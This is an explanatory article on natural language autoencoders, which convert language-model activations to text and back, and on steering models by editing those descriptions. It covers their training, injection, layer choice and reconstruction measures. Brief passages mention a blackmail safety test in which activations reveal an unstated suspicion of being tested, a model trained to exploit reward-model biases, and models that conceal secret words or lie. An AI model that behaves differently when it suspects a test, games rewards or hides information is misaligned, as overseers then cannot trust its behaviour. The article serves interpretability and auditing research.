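# Steering language models by editing text descriptions of their activations

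## Activations, steering and the idea of a round trip through text

Steering a language model by editing a text description of its activations is an experimental technique from interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A second model turns one such list into a few paragraphs of English, and a person or a program changes some of the words. A third model turns both the original and the edited text back into numbers, and the researcher adds the difference between the two results to the first model's activations as it runs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the main tool for this, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published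 the paper in May 2026.

This method is attractive because people can read the instruction. Other methods of changing a model's internal state add a vector of a few thousand numbers, and a reader has to trust the label its maker gave it. Here the change also exists as two versions of a text, which anyone can compare. However, nothing guarantees that the numbers represent what the text appears to mean.

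### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first converts each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block moves information between token positions, and a second block, a small neural network, processes the information within each position. Each block adds an update to the vector it receives rather than overwriting it, so the vector that leaves a layer is the vector that entered plus two updates.

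Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares it to a memory or communication channel that all the blocks read from and write to. Each token position has its own residual stream vector, and after the last layer the model converts it into probabilities for the next token.

From here on, an activation means the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token. Its length depends on the model. It has 2,048 numbers in Qwen3-1.7B, the small open model that *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) steered by text edits. A single number seldom has a meaning by itself, because models spread a concept over many numbers and use each number for many concepts. Concepts often behave more like directions. A particular pattern of increases and decreases across the whole vector makes a concept such as "Spanish" or "rabbit"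 more present, and the reverse pattern makes it less present.

### Reading an activation and changing it

A linear probe is the simplest tool for reading activations. A researcher picks a yes-or-no question, such as whether the text is in Spanish, and collects activations from examples with known answers. The researcher then fits one weight for each number in the activation, so that the weighted sum separates the yes cases from the no cases. Probes take little compute, but each one detects only what the researcher chose to look for.

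A sparse autoencoder can be trained without deciding in advance what to look for. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reported that these directions were easier to interpret than those from alternative methods. The directions are unlabelled, so a person or another language model has to work out a label for each one from the texts that activate it most strongly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts this with NLAs, which use an English description instead of a learned dictionary.

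The usual way to change an activation is to add a steering vector. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on the word "Love" and again on "Hate", recorded the activations at the same layer, and subtracted the second from the first. They then added a multiple of this difference while the model processed the prompt "I hate you because". The model normally continued with an insult, but with steering it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The effect depends heavily on the layer. When a vector for weddings was added at the best layer of the older model GPT-2-XL, more than 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it, and the effect declined at layers after the sixth. Later methods average over many examples, subtracting the mean activation of one set from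 that of another to get a difference-of-means direction. Someone has to assemble and label both sets, so Vitenko tested whether an edited sentence could specify the change instead.

Activation patching replaces an activation, whereas steering adds to it. A researcher runs the model on two different prompts, copies an activation from one run into the same place in the other, and checks whether the output changes. If it does, the model relies on the activation at that place. The drawback is that the researcher must first write a second prompt that puts the model in the desired state.

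Probing activations and changing them can lead to different conclusions about how a model works, as research on rhyming couplets shows. *Where's the Plan?* tested three families of models. At the break between the two lines, a probe could recover the coming rhyme in all three families, and more easily in larger models. But patching there had almost no effect on the rhyme except in Gemma-3-27B. The other models kept taking their rhyme from the last word of the first line. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, however, changed the rhyme in several models by adding a steering vector at the end of the preceding line. Both results can be true, because a strong enough steering vector may redirect a model at a position it normally makes little use of. Successful steering is therefore weaker evidence of how a model normally works than it seems.

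### The loop, step by step

An NLA is a pair of language models. The activation verbalizer (AV) takes an activation and writes a description of it. The activation reconstructor (AR) takes a description and outputs an activation. Both start as copies of the target model, the model under study, whose weights stay fixed. Training adjusts the pair so that the AR can rebuild the original activation more closely from the AV's description.

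With a trained pair, the loop runs as follows:

1. Run the target model on some text and record the activation at one layer and one token.
2. Have the AV write a description of that activation.
3. Edit the description.
4. Pass the original and the edited description through the AR, which gives two activations.
5. Subtract the first from the second. The result is the edit direction. Scale it to a chosen length, the steering strength, which researchers usually state as a fraction of the length of the recorded activation.
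6. Add the scaled vector to the target model's activation at the same layer and token, let the model continue, and compare the output with that of an unedited run.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues demonstrated the loop on a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Without steering, Claude tends to end the second line with "rabbit". In earlier work on Claude Haiku 3.5, Lindsey and colleagues had found candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" in the model's internal state at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 and took the activation at the line break. The AV's description of that activation mentions comic verse and animals and repeats the word "rabbit" many times.

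The researchers rewrote every part of the description related to the rabbit rhyme, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house", and "carrots" to "cheese". They left the prompt unchanged, so it still mentioned a carrot and its first line still ended in "grab it". They used the AR to convert both descriptions into activations, then added the difference at the line break only. If the description had picked out a plan that the model uses, the second line should end in "mouse", even though "mouse" does not rhyme with "grab it". The line ended in "mouse" about half the time.

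Step 5 adds only the difference to the activation, which preserves whatever the description missed. A description of a few hundred words cannot hold everything in an activation, so replacing the activation with the AR's version of the edited text would discard the rest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried this replacement, which they call direct patching and which is simpler because it skips the subtraction.

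### How this differs from editing a prompt, a chain of thought or weights

Turner and colleagues classify ways of influencing a trained model by what they intervene on: the weights, the selection of output tokens, the prompt, the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) or the activations. Steering by edited descriptions intervenes on the activations, although it resembles prompting because it involves so much text. The target model receives an edited description only as a vector, usually at a single layer and a single token. By contrast, a user who adds "make it about a mouse" to a prompt gives the model new tokens, which every layer processes, and the model may comply, refuse or remark on the request.

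Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Changing a sentence in it is close to changing the prompt, because the model reads its own earlier output as it continues. But this method can only edit reasoning that the model has written down. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a safety test in which Claude has the chance to blackmail an engineer. In some transcripts, the written reasoning contains no suspicion of a test, while the AV's descriptions include the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If the description is right, the activations contain a suspicion to edit that does not appear in the chain of thought.

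Training sets a model's weights, which are the same for every input. Fine-tuning a model to prefer mice would alter all its later conversations, and Turner and colleagues cite several studies in which simple fine-tuning or weight editing harmed performance elsewhere. An activation edit leaves the weights unchanged and lasts only for one run, though it can garble that run's output if the added vector is too long.

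### Where the idea came from

The idea of converting activations to text and back predates the working systems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt with a written 2023 proposal for a similar architecture, which the two called a Consistency Lens.

The first methods for reading activations as text worked in one direction only, from activation to text. SelfIE (Chen et al., 2024) and Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) insert an activation into a prompt template and let an ordinary language model complete the text. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) trained a model for the task, using activations paired with questions and answers. They criticized probes for returning only a number or a single token, which limits what a probe can capture. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* extended the training to more varied data. When asked about a model that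 other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever stating it, the resulting readers could extract the word. All such training needs examples with known answers, and nobody knows the right answers for most of what an activation contains.

Earlier work also edited a readable form of the internal state and translated it back. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) described several existing tools, including sparse autoencoders, as encoders and decoders. The encoder converts the internal state into readable features, a person can change a feature, and the decoder converts the result back. In the paper's example, a model completes "My favorite color is" with "blue" before the change and "red" after it. The person editing could only adjust features on a fixed list, not write free text.

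Slava Chalnev joined the two lines of work in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, an interim report on the forum LessWrong. No collection of activations with correct descriptions exists to train on, so Chalnev borrowed an idea from translation, where a text translated into another language and back should roughly match the original. Chalnev trained one model to describe activations from Qwen3-8B and another to rebuild the activations from the descriptions, using the match between original and rebuilt activations as the training signal for both. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had independently arrived at nearly the same design and learned of Chalnev's version while preparing their paper.

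Their paper applied the method to four Claude models and used it in safety audits before release. Steering was a side matter. They write that they wanted to show that the descriptions have some causal connection to the model's outputs, not to outperform existing steering methods. Others could soon go further with kitft's collection *NLA Models*, which offered trained pairs for Llama, Gemma and Qwen models for download. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested AVs on fine-tuned copies of the models they were trained for, as an auditor might have to. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used NLAs to describe the difference between a model and its fine-tuned copy. In November 2026 Vitenko made steering the main purpose, with edits meant to stop a model from needlessly rechecking its work.

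### Three questions about the loop

The AR can use only the information in the description, and how much of the activation is lost varies with the type of text. Vitenko measured reconstruction on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation. The score was 0.63 on web and chat text and 0.30 on the reasoning traces that the method was supposed to steer.

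The text can be false because the training signal depends only on the match between activations. In one of Chalnev's examples, the model was processing a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, but the description had Sarah giving away marbles. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an NLA whose training started from deliberately implausible statements. After training, it rebuilt activations almost as accurately as a normal NLA, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

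Finally, an edit may not have the effect its text describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that, in their couplet example, writing "mouse" into the description might just make the word "mouse" more likely, with no plan involved. Vitenko's edits shortened the model's reasoning, but Vitenko did not test whether generic hand-written texts, put through the AR without a description from the AV, would have shortened it just as well.

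## How an activation is turned into text

An activation verbalizer (AV) writes a description from one activation and a fixed prompt, without seeing the text that the target model was processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train a copy of the target model to do only this. One released AV, *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av*, is not useful as a general-purpose language model, according to its download page.

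### From a vector to a paragraph

The prompt describes the AV as a "meticulous AI researcher" studying activation vectors and requests an explanation made of four or five snippets of text. It also contains a placeholder token between two tags. The researchers replace this token's embedding, the vector that would normally enter the first layer, with the activation, which comes from another model's run. All the other tokens keep their ordinary embeddings.

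Before inserting the activation, the method divides it by its length, which leaves only its direction, and multiplies it by a fixed number, the injection scale. Every activation therefore enters the AV at the same length. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* justifies this step by noting that lengths vary considerably between models, token positions and fine-tuned copies. The drawback is that a description cannot reflect the activation's original length.

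The AV then writes its description at temperature 1, drawing each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so the same activation gives a somewhat different description each time. Anyone who edits a description is therefore editing one of many possible samples. The AVs for Claude write about 500 tokens per activation. The released AVs for open models average 130, according to *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*.

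### Why the injected vector is long

In the open models, the injected vector is much longer than a typical token embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the early layers, which normally process embeddings, would distort a shorter vector. Each block's update changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one, so a long activation could pass through these layers almost unchanged and reach the depth where the copied weights can decode it. The researchers have not studied this mechanism closely.

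They chose the scale by experiment. At each candidate scale, they trained one AV on activations with the right texts and another on activations with shuffled texts. A larger gap in final training loss between the two meant that the first AV was using more information from the activations. Across several open models, the best scale was roughly the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the relevant layer, the length that three quarters of activations do not exceed. AVs are quite sensitive to the scale. In informal trials, passing the activation through a small learned transformation before insertion worked slightly better.

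Other researchers insert the activation differently. The Activation Oracles that Anthropic and outside collaborators trained leave the placeholder's embedding alone and add the activation after the second layer:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the vector already at the placeholder, v is the activation, and the bars stand for length. The added vector is always as long as the one already there. The team first tried replacing the existing vector, but when they did this after the second layer, the vectors at the placeholder grew up to 100,000-fold during training. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that on Qwen3-8B every run with NLA-style replacement did significantly worse than addition, though they ran no formal comparison. They too found that a stronger injection helps a little. A later open NLA, *qwen3.6-27b-nla-rl*, also matches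 the length of the existing vector and injects at layer 1. It is still unclear how best to feed an activation to a language model.

### What a description contains

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, print some descriptions beside their source texts. One source is an announcement from a university's Korean language programme, which offers the winner of an event Cornell gift cards and breaks off at "would like to raise awareness of". The AV's description has three paragraphs:

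- The opening paragraph gives the setting and genre: "UC Berkeley student organization presentation in US, promoting Korean language club", with further details about cultural lunches.
- The middle paragraph is about purpose and tone. It mentions "promotional goals" and gives a quotation that is close to the real wording but not exact.
- The closing paragraph begins with "Final token", repeats the unfinished phrase in several versions, and lists likely continuations, among them "Korean culture" and "Korean language learning".

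The theme, the tone and the expected continuation all fit, but Berkeley is wrong. Such mixtures of sound themes and invented details are common.

The layout comes from training, not from the activation. In the warm start, the AV learns to imitate summaries by another model, which was instructed to describe the features most useful for predicting the next tokens, ending with one about the very end of the text. The layout persists through later training. The interpretability platform Neuronpedia noted in a post on its collaboration with Anthropic that the released AVs had settled on three paragraphs, two on the wider context and one on the token itself.

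The description's paragraph on the final token can be wrong about the text but still indicate what the model expects to come next. In the carrot couplet, the description gave the final token as "rabbit" followed by a newline, but "rabbit" belonged to the line Claude had not yet written. An editor therefore cannot always tell from the wording whether a phrase refers to text the model has read or text it expects.

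### Readers that answer questions

Most earlier trained readers need a question to answer about the activations. To train theirs, Pan and colleagues put an instruction such as "Imagine you are a pirate" before an ordinary request and recorded the target model's activations. Another model wrote questions and answers about the behaviour to expect, for example that the assistant will speak like a pirate. A copy of the target model then learned to produce each answer from the activations and the question. The dataset held 16,732 such items. In some of them, the researchers withheld the instruction's activations, so the reader could not copy the answer from those and had to use the information that attention had carried into later tokens.

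Pan and colleagues tested this reader on a target model that was secretly playing one of 25 scientists. The reader identified the scientist from activations on the user's messages more often than GPT-4 did from the full dialogue, by 18.7 percentage points. It also beat SelfIE, which uses an untrained model as the reader, by 77.3 points. They attribute the weakness of untrained readers to the mismatch between activations and embeddings. NLAs face the same problem, because an untrained copy of the target model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of an embedding.

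| | Activation verbalizer | LatentQA decoder | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations come from | One token at one layer, usually two-thirds of the way through | Many tokens at layer 15 of Llama-3-8B | One or many tokens, at 25%, 50% or 75% depth |
| They enter the reader | In place of an embedding | At layer 0 | Added after the second layer |
| Prompt | The same request for a description every time | Any question | The layer number and any question |
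| Training rewards | A description from which the AR can rebuild the activation | The known answer | The known answer, or the right neighbouring tokens |

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that developers also validate an NLA by measuring how much of the activation the AR can rebuild from the text. This check isn't available for a question reader.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that unprompted statements are stronger evidence than answers to questions. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. If a researcher asks a reader whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker, the question itself suggests an answer, which the reader may give without drawing on the activation. The AV's descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the reply began, and the AV's prompt could not have suggested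 Russian because it mentions no language. The researchers add that they would have struggled to think of the right question in advance.

This argument rules out only one source of error. The AV is a language model too, and its developers concede that it could infer things the activation does not encode. The AV may also leave out the property a researcher cares about, which is the main reason to want a reader that can answer questions.

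The evidence supports some caution about question readers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues further trained several AVs on Pan and colleagues' data to answer questions. Scores shifted by about 10% in either direction when the researchers reworded a question, for instance from why the assistant gave an answer to whether it did so out of ethical concern. On a query about bypassing electronic locks, one reader invented a rationale about memorable brand names. The researchers attributed some of this to their minimal training recipe, which used one narrow dataset.

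Bauer and colleagues attribute another part of the problem to scoring. Activation Oracles built on Qwen tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, meaning telling users what they want to hear, one scored 50% accuracy, no better than chance. But when the researchers compared how strongly it favoured "Yes" in each case, it ranked a sycophantic case above a non-sycophantic one 83% of the time. The oracle had picked up the information, but its threshold for answering "Yes" was too high. Asking repeatedly also helps. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of ten samples agreed, the answer was right 94.3% of the time, but only about a fifth of cases reached that agreement.

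PastLens is a more practical way to prepare a question reader than NLA training. It takes less compute and trains a model to reproduce up to 50 of the tokens before a given activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, after the same training on questions, PastLens readers often matched those that had started as AVs. Both did better than a model with no such preparation. More reinforcement learning of the AV did not reliably help, and the warm-start version was sometimes the better starting point. On one test, however, PastLens readers prepared with two or three million examples generated attempts at the preceding text instead of answering the question.

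### Choosing the layer and the token

Each AV trains on a single layer. The released ones read layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, layer 32 of one Gemma-3 model, layer 41 of another, and layer 53 of Llama-3.3-70B, all about two-thirds of the way through. Bauer and colleagues found that question readers on Qwen3-8B performed best at a similar depth, 62%, when reading a single layer, and that reading five neighbouring layers together worked better than reading one.

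A layer that works well on average can still be the wrong one for a particular concept. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in a reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. An AV applied to a layer just before the midpoint produced descriptions that mentioned reward-model bias. AVs applied to a layer two-thirds of the way through produced descriptions that mentioned individual biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but not the general concept of reward-model bias.

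Feeding an AV activations from a layer it did not train on is a partial solution. The forum post *Exploring Generalization in NLA's* tested this across 28 layers and found that descriptions got worse the further a layer was from the training layer. Rescaling the activations made almost no difference, so their length was not the cause. The post suggests training a few AVs at layers spread through the network. However, when Bazzani and Mossing tested six models that conceal a secret word, their baseline AV, trained on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, revealed the word more reliably from earlier layers. Presumably the word was enough easier to find in those layers to outweigh the mismatch.

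The choice of token matters at least as much. An activation depends only on its own token and those before it, and activations at neighbouring tokens can hold very different information. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* shows this with word analogies. The researchers took the activation for a word such as "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman", and gave the result to an AV. When the activations came from the words' own tokens, 80–87% of descriptions named the target, here "queen", and almost none named the subtracted word. This is encouraging for a method that relies on differences, because the AV had never trained on sums or differences of activations. But when the activations came from the formatting token shortly afterwards that names the next speaker, the descriptions mentioned none of the four words.

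Describing every token in a long transcript takes too much compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the practical limit at about ten thousand tokens. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* compares ways for an auditor to choose which tokens to describe, using 4.7 million descriptions that another model had judged for relevance to a threat, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a document. A ranker that used only a token's place in the chat (system message, user message, reply or the formatting between them) usually outperformed signals computed from the model's activations, attention or predictions. By selecting 5% of tokens, it kept at least 95.8% of the success rate of describing every token on three of four datasets. On the fourth, a collection of lies and honest answers by the models, it kept 81.3%, because the evidence was spread over the whole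 conversation. Success meant finding at least one relevant description. When the researchers required three, the figure for the dataset of concealed words fell from 95.8% to 56.8%.

### Giving the AV more to read

Bazzani and Mossing changed the AV's input to try to extend it beyond one layer and one token. All their variants use Qwen3-8B, and their baseline reads one activation from layer 24.

Their multilayer AV receives 28 activations from the same token, one from each of layers 8 to 35. The AR still rebuilds only the layer-24 activation, since rebuilding more layers brought no clear benefit. This variant was better at revealing the six secret words that the baseline had found more easily in early layers. It also named concepts injected at layer 12 more often, unsurprisingly, since its input now included that layer. On the other tests it did about as well as the baseline or better.

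The next variant adds a summary of earlier positions as a 29th vector, z:

z = softmax(τ q̂ K̂ᵀ) V

Here q̂ is the current activation, scaled to length 1. K̂ and V are two learned transformations of all earlier layer-24 activations, with the rows of K̂ also scaled to length 1. The softmax turns the match between q̂ and each row of K̂ into weights that add up to 1, and z is the average of the rows of V under those weights. The learned number τ controls how much of the weight goes to the best matches. The addition helped with one test, assigning prose written between 1700 and 1920 to the right period, and made little difference elsewhere.

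Giving the AV twelve consecutive activations directly produced a similar gain on historical period, but the descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source text, compared with 2.8 for the baseline. An AR that received only the last twelve tokens of the text reached an FVE of 0.64, against about 0.8 for the full system, so descriptions that rely on quotation could score well while giving a reader little information about how the model interpreted the text. The other test scores show no sign of serious harm so far.

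Bazzani and Mossing then combined the 28 layers and the summary of earlier positions with a short final phase that rewarded true claims. The combination beat the baseline on most tests, but it was no better at guessing the age of a blog's author or telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The researchers suspect the activations may contain little information about either.

For long transcripts, they instead averaged activations over a window of neighbouring tokens, so that one description covers many positions. Whether this helps depends on how widely the information is spread. Descriptions reveal a secret word mostly at the start of the assistant's turn, so the word was recovered steadily less often as the window grew. When the model had made up a fact, descriptions of any token in the invented passage were about equally likely to reveal this, so detection improved until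 the window became longer than the passage.

An AV trained on windows of 4 to 256 tokens in a quarter of its examples performed better on wide windows, both for secret words and for injected concepts. On single tokens it performed much like the multilayer AV, apart from an unexplained gain on secret words. But its AR learns to reconstruct the average over the window, so an edited description of a window would give a direction for that average, not for any single token.

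## How text is turned back into an activation, and how the pair is trained

The activation reconstructor (AR), the simpler half of the pair, turns the edited text into a vector, and the edit affects the target model only through that vector. The AR generates no text and uses no random sampling, so it always produces the same vector from the same text.

### From a description to a vector

The AR starts as a copy of the target model that ends at the layer under study. If the activations come from layer 20, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues remove every later layer, along with the final step that turns vectors into predictions of the next token. *Exploring generalization in NLAs*, which describes a small reproduction, explains that running the extra layers would only add computation.

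The description goes into a fixed prompt that begins "Summary of the following text:", encloses the description in two tags, and ends with an opening summary tag. The shortened model processes the whole prompt, and the AR keeps only the activation at the last token, where attention can gather information from the entire description.

That activation is not yet the answer. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out, it is the model's state after reading a fixed prompt with a description inside. The goal is the state the model was in while reading the original text. A learned affine map, which multiplies by a matrix and then adds a fixed vector, converts one into the other:

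ĥ = W a + b

Here *a* is the activation at the prompt's last token, *ĥ* is the reconstruction, and *W* and *b* are learned. Vitenko leaves out *b*, as does AlexWortega in *Qwen3-1.7B Natural Language Autoencoder*, a small reproduction on Hugging Face. AlexWortega's *W* starts as the identity matrix, so before training the AR outputs *a* unchanged. In *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, Chalnev uses a small learned layer to score every token of the description, and the reconstruction is a weighted average of all the tokens' activations instead of a function of the last one alone.

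Training scales the original activation and the reconstruction to length 1 before comparing them, so the AR learns to reconstruct only the activation's direction. Anyone who steers with an edit therefore has to choose the strength separately.

### The warm start

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first started both the AV and the AR as plain copies of the target model, but training was unstable. The AR can learn little from the nonsense an untrained AV produces, and the AV's descriptions get uninformative scores when the AR is poor. In some of these early runs, reconstructions improved but the descriptions became garbled.

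The researchers therefore train each half separately first, on activations paired with another model's summaries. To make a pair, they cut a snippet of text at a random point and record the target model's activation at the last token. They then show the snippet to Claude Opus 4.5 and ask it for four or five predictive features, focusing on what a language model must be "thinking about" where the text ends.

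One snippet, about a purge at the Korean court in 1519, breaks off mid-name at "the Annals of the Jos". Claude's summary mentions the formal style of a historical chronicle, an expected account of a cabinet meeting, and finally the need to complete "Joseon Dynasty" before anything else. The AV learns to write this summary from the activation, and the AR learns to output the activation from the summary. Vitenko used about 500,000 positions from 100,000 web documents in this stage and trained the AV and AR on separate documents.

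Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness". Claude sees the text but not the activation, so its summary is a guess about what some language model might attend to. An AV that learns from such guesses may start with Claude's assumptions about how models think. The researchers accept that this introduces unknown biases. To limit them, they mostly used ordinary documents rather than chats, because chats would make Claude more likely to speculate about an AI assistant's thoughts. They did not study how well this precaution works.

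*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested the effect of the summaries by tampering with them, using an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. In one run, every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the AV reliably added this sentence to its descriptions, but joint training removed it completely in fewer than 100 of about 780 steps. In another run, Claude wove a love of Carthage into the summaries, and after 200 steps only 0.6% of descriptions still mentioned the city. This is probably because descriptions are limited to 150 tokens, so words that do not help the AR take up space that useful words could fill.

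False summaries were much harder to remove. In the run that began with deliberately implausible statements, the AR's reconstruction score after the warm start was 0.33, compared with 0.61 in the normal run. Joint training nearly closed this gap, with final scores of 0.68 and 0.70, but the statements hardly became more plausible. Training therefore removes a bias that carries no information about the activation, but it can keep falsehoods that vary with the text in a way the AR can learn. However, the summaries were not entirely false, because Claude nearly always quoted the snippet's final word correctly, even when told to make everything false.

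Which habits persist also depends on how the AV and AR adapt to each other. Chalnev, who used questions about activations and the prediction of nearby tokens for the warm start, expects joint training to reinforce whatever the AV does at the beginning. The AR would learn to rebuild activations from what the AV first produces, whether descriptions or guesses at the original text, and training would then reward the AV for producing more of the same.

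### One objective, two updates

After the warm start, the halves train together to reduce a single quantity, the expected squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction:

L = E[ ‖h − AR(z)‖² ], with z drawn from AV(· | h)

The average covers activations h from a large collection of texts and the descriptions z that the AV might write for each activation. φ stands for the AV's weights and θ for the AR's.

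For the AR, this is ordinary regression. Its weights affect L only through its output, so the gradient, which gives the direction in weight space that raises the error fastest, is

∇θ L = E[ ∇θ ‖h − AR(z)‖² ]

The AV writes a description of each activation in a batch. One gradient descent step then trains the AR to predict each original activation from its description.

The AV needs a different method because its output is made of separate words. A small change in its weights makes "rabbit" slightly more probable, but there is no slightly different word for the description to contain. The error therefore cannot pass back through the text in the way it passes back through a network's layers. Chalnev tried a smooth approximation that would let it do so, but had not got it to work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which the AV tries out descriptions and receives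 a reward for each:

r(h, z) = −‖h − AR(z)‖²

For a given activation, the expected reward is the sum of r(h, z) over all possible descriptions, each weighted by its probability AV(z | h). Within a training step the AR counts as fixed, so only the probabilities depend on φ. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, which gives

∇φ E[r] = E[ r(h, z) · ∇φ log AV(z | h) ]

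The right-hand side requires only sampled descriptions, their rewards, and the gradient of the log-probability that the AV gave to each description, so no gradient has to pass through the words.

Raw rewards make this estimate noisy, since some activations are harder to rebuild than others whatever the AV writes. For the open models, the researchers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares descriptions of the same activation. The AV writes a group of them, and each receives a relative score:

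Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (their standard deviation)

Suppose four descriptions of one activation lead to squared errors of 0.20, 0.24, 0.28 and 0.32. Their relative scores are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The update makes the first two descriptions more probable and the last two less probable. Bazzani and Mossing used groups of eight, as did Vitenko, whose run scored about 3.1 million descriptions in all.

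Each description gets a single score, so when a description scores well, training makes any false phrases in it more probable along with the phrases that raised the score. Chalnev suggests crediting each token separately, which should be possible because the AR's gradients contain information about how each token affects the reconstruction.

A penalty keeps the AV from drifting too far from a reference model. It is proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how much the two models' next-token probabilities differ. The reference is usually the AV as it was after the warm start, and both Bazzani and Mossing and Vitenko multiply the divergence by 0.01. Chalnev instead used the original language model, which favours coherent text in general over the style of the warm start.

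Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed the reward to the negative logarithm of the error, so reducing an error from 0.40 to 0.20 raises the reward as much as reducing it from 0.10 to 0.05. They did this because a few extremely long activations in Gemma-3-27B produced huge errors, but scaling every activation to length 1 has since solved that problem. In informal trials without the logarithm, training was slower, but the descriptions were much better written and more coherent at the same reconstruction quality.

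### What earns a high reward

The training objective has no term for truth or readability. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this and found that the quality of the writing declined steadily during training.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, worked out more exactly what the objective can reward. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos, where cos is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Maximizing the reward therefore means maximizing the cosine. Many different activations can make the AV produce the same text, and the AR has to output one vector for all of them. The best output is their average, scaled to length 1.

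If the AR has learned its task well, an edit direction is roughly the difference between the average activation that fits the original text and the average activation that fits the edited text. However, the AR has trained only on text from the warm start and from the AV, so it has to extrapolate if an edited description is unlike anything the AV would write.

A description can also contain true information that does not improve its score. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations that point up, down, left and right. A description that says "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right still average to zero, as all four do, so the best possible error is 2 with or without the description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* makes the related point that the score compares a reconstruction with only one activation, not a set of candidates.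 Training therefore does not require a description to rule out other accounts of that activation.

### Measuring the reconstruction

Squared errors are hard to interpret without something to compare them with. Researchers therefore report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. The denominator, the baseline variance, is the error from guessing h̄ every time. Always guessing h̄ therefore scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

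Suppose the baseline variance is 0.80, which is realistic given that AlexWortega measured 0.78 on Qwen3-1.7B. An FVE of 0.70 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, a squared error of 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24. Setting 2 − 2 cos = 0.24 gives a cosine of 0.88, or an angle of about 28 degrees. The error vector has a length of √0.24, or about 0.49, which is about half the length of the activation. With the same baseline, an FVE of 0.35 corresponds to a cosine of 0.74.

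A reconstruction with an error of this size can still be matched to its original. Chalnev's reconstructions reached a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and 95.7% of them were closer to their own original than to any other activation in a pool of 1,000.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically reach an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of joint training. Other groups' results are mostly similar:

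| Source | Target model | FVE after warm start | FVE after joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Gemma-3-27B | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Lek and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | about 0.75 |
| *How robust are natural language autoencoders* | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Vitenko | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| AlexWortega | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.35 | 0.36–0.40 |

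The 0.61 in the third row is probably high because the AR worked from Claude's summaries, whereas a full round trip uses the AV's own descriptions. AlexWortega measured both after the warm start and got 0.46 with another model's summaries and 0.35 with the AV's descriptions. The amount of data also matters. The released pair for Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.752, according to *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av*, and the team that got 0.70 on the same model attributes its lower score to using a fifth as many documents.

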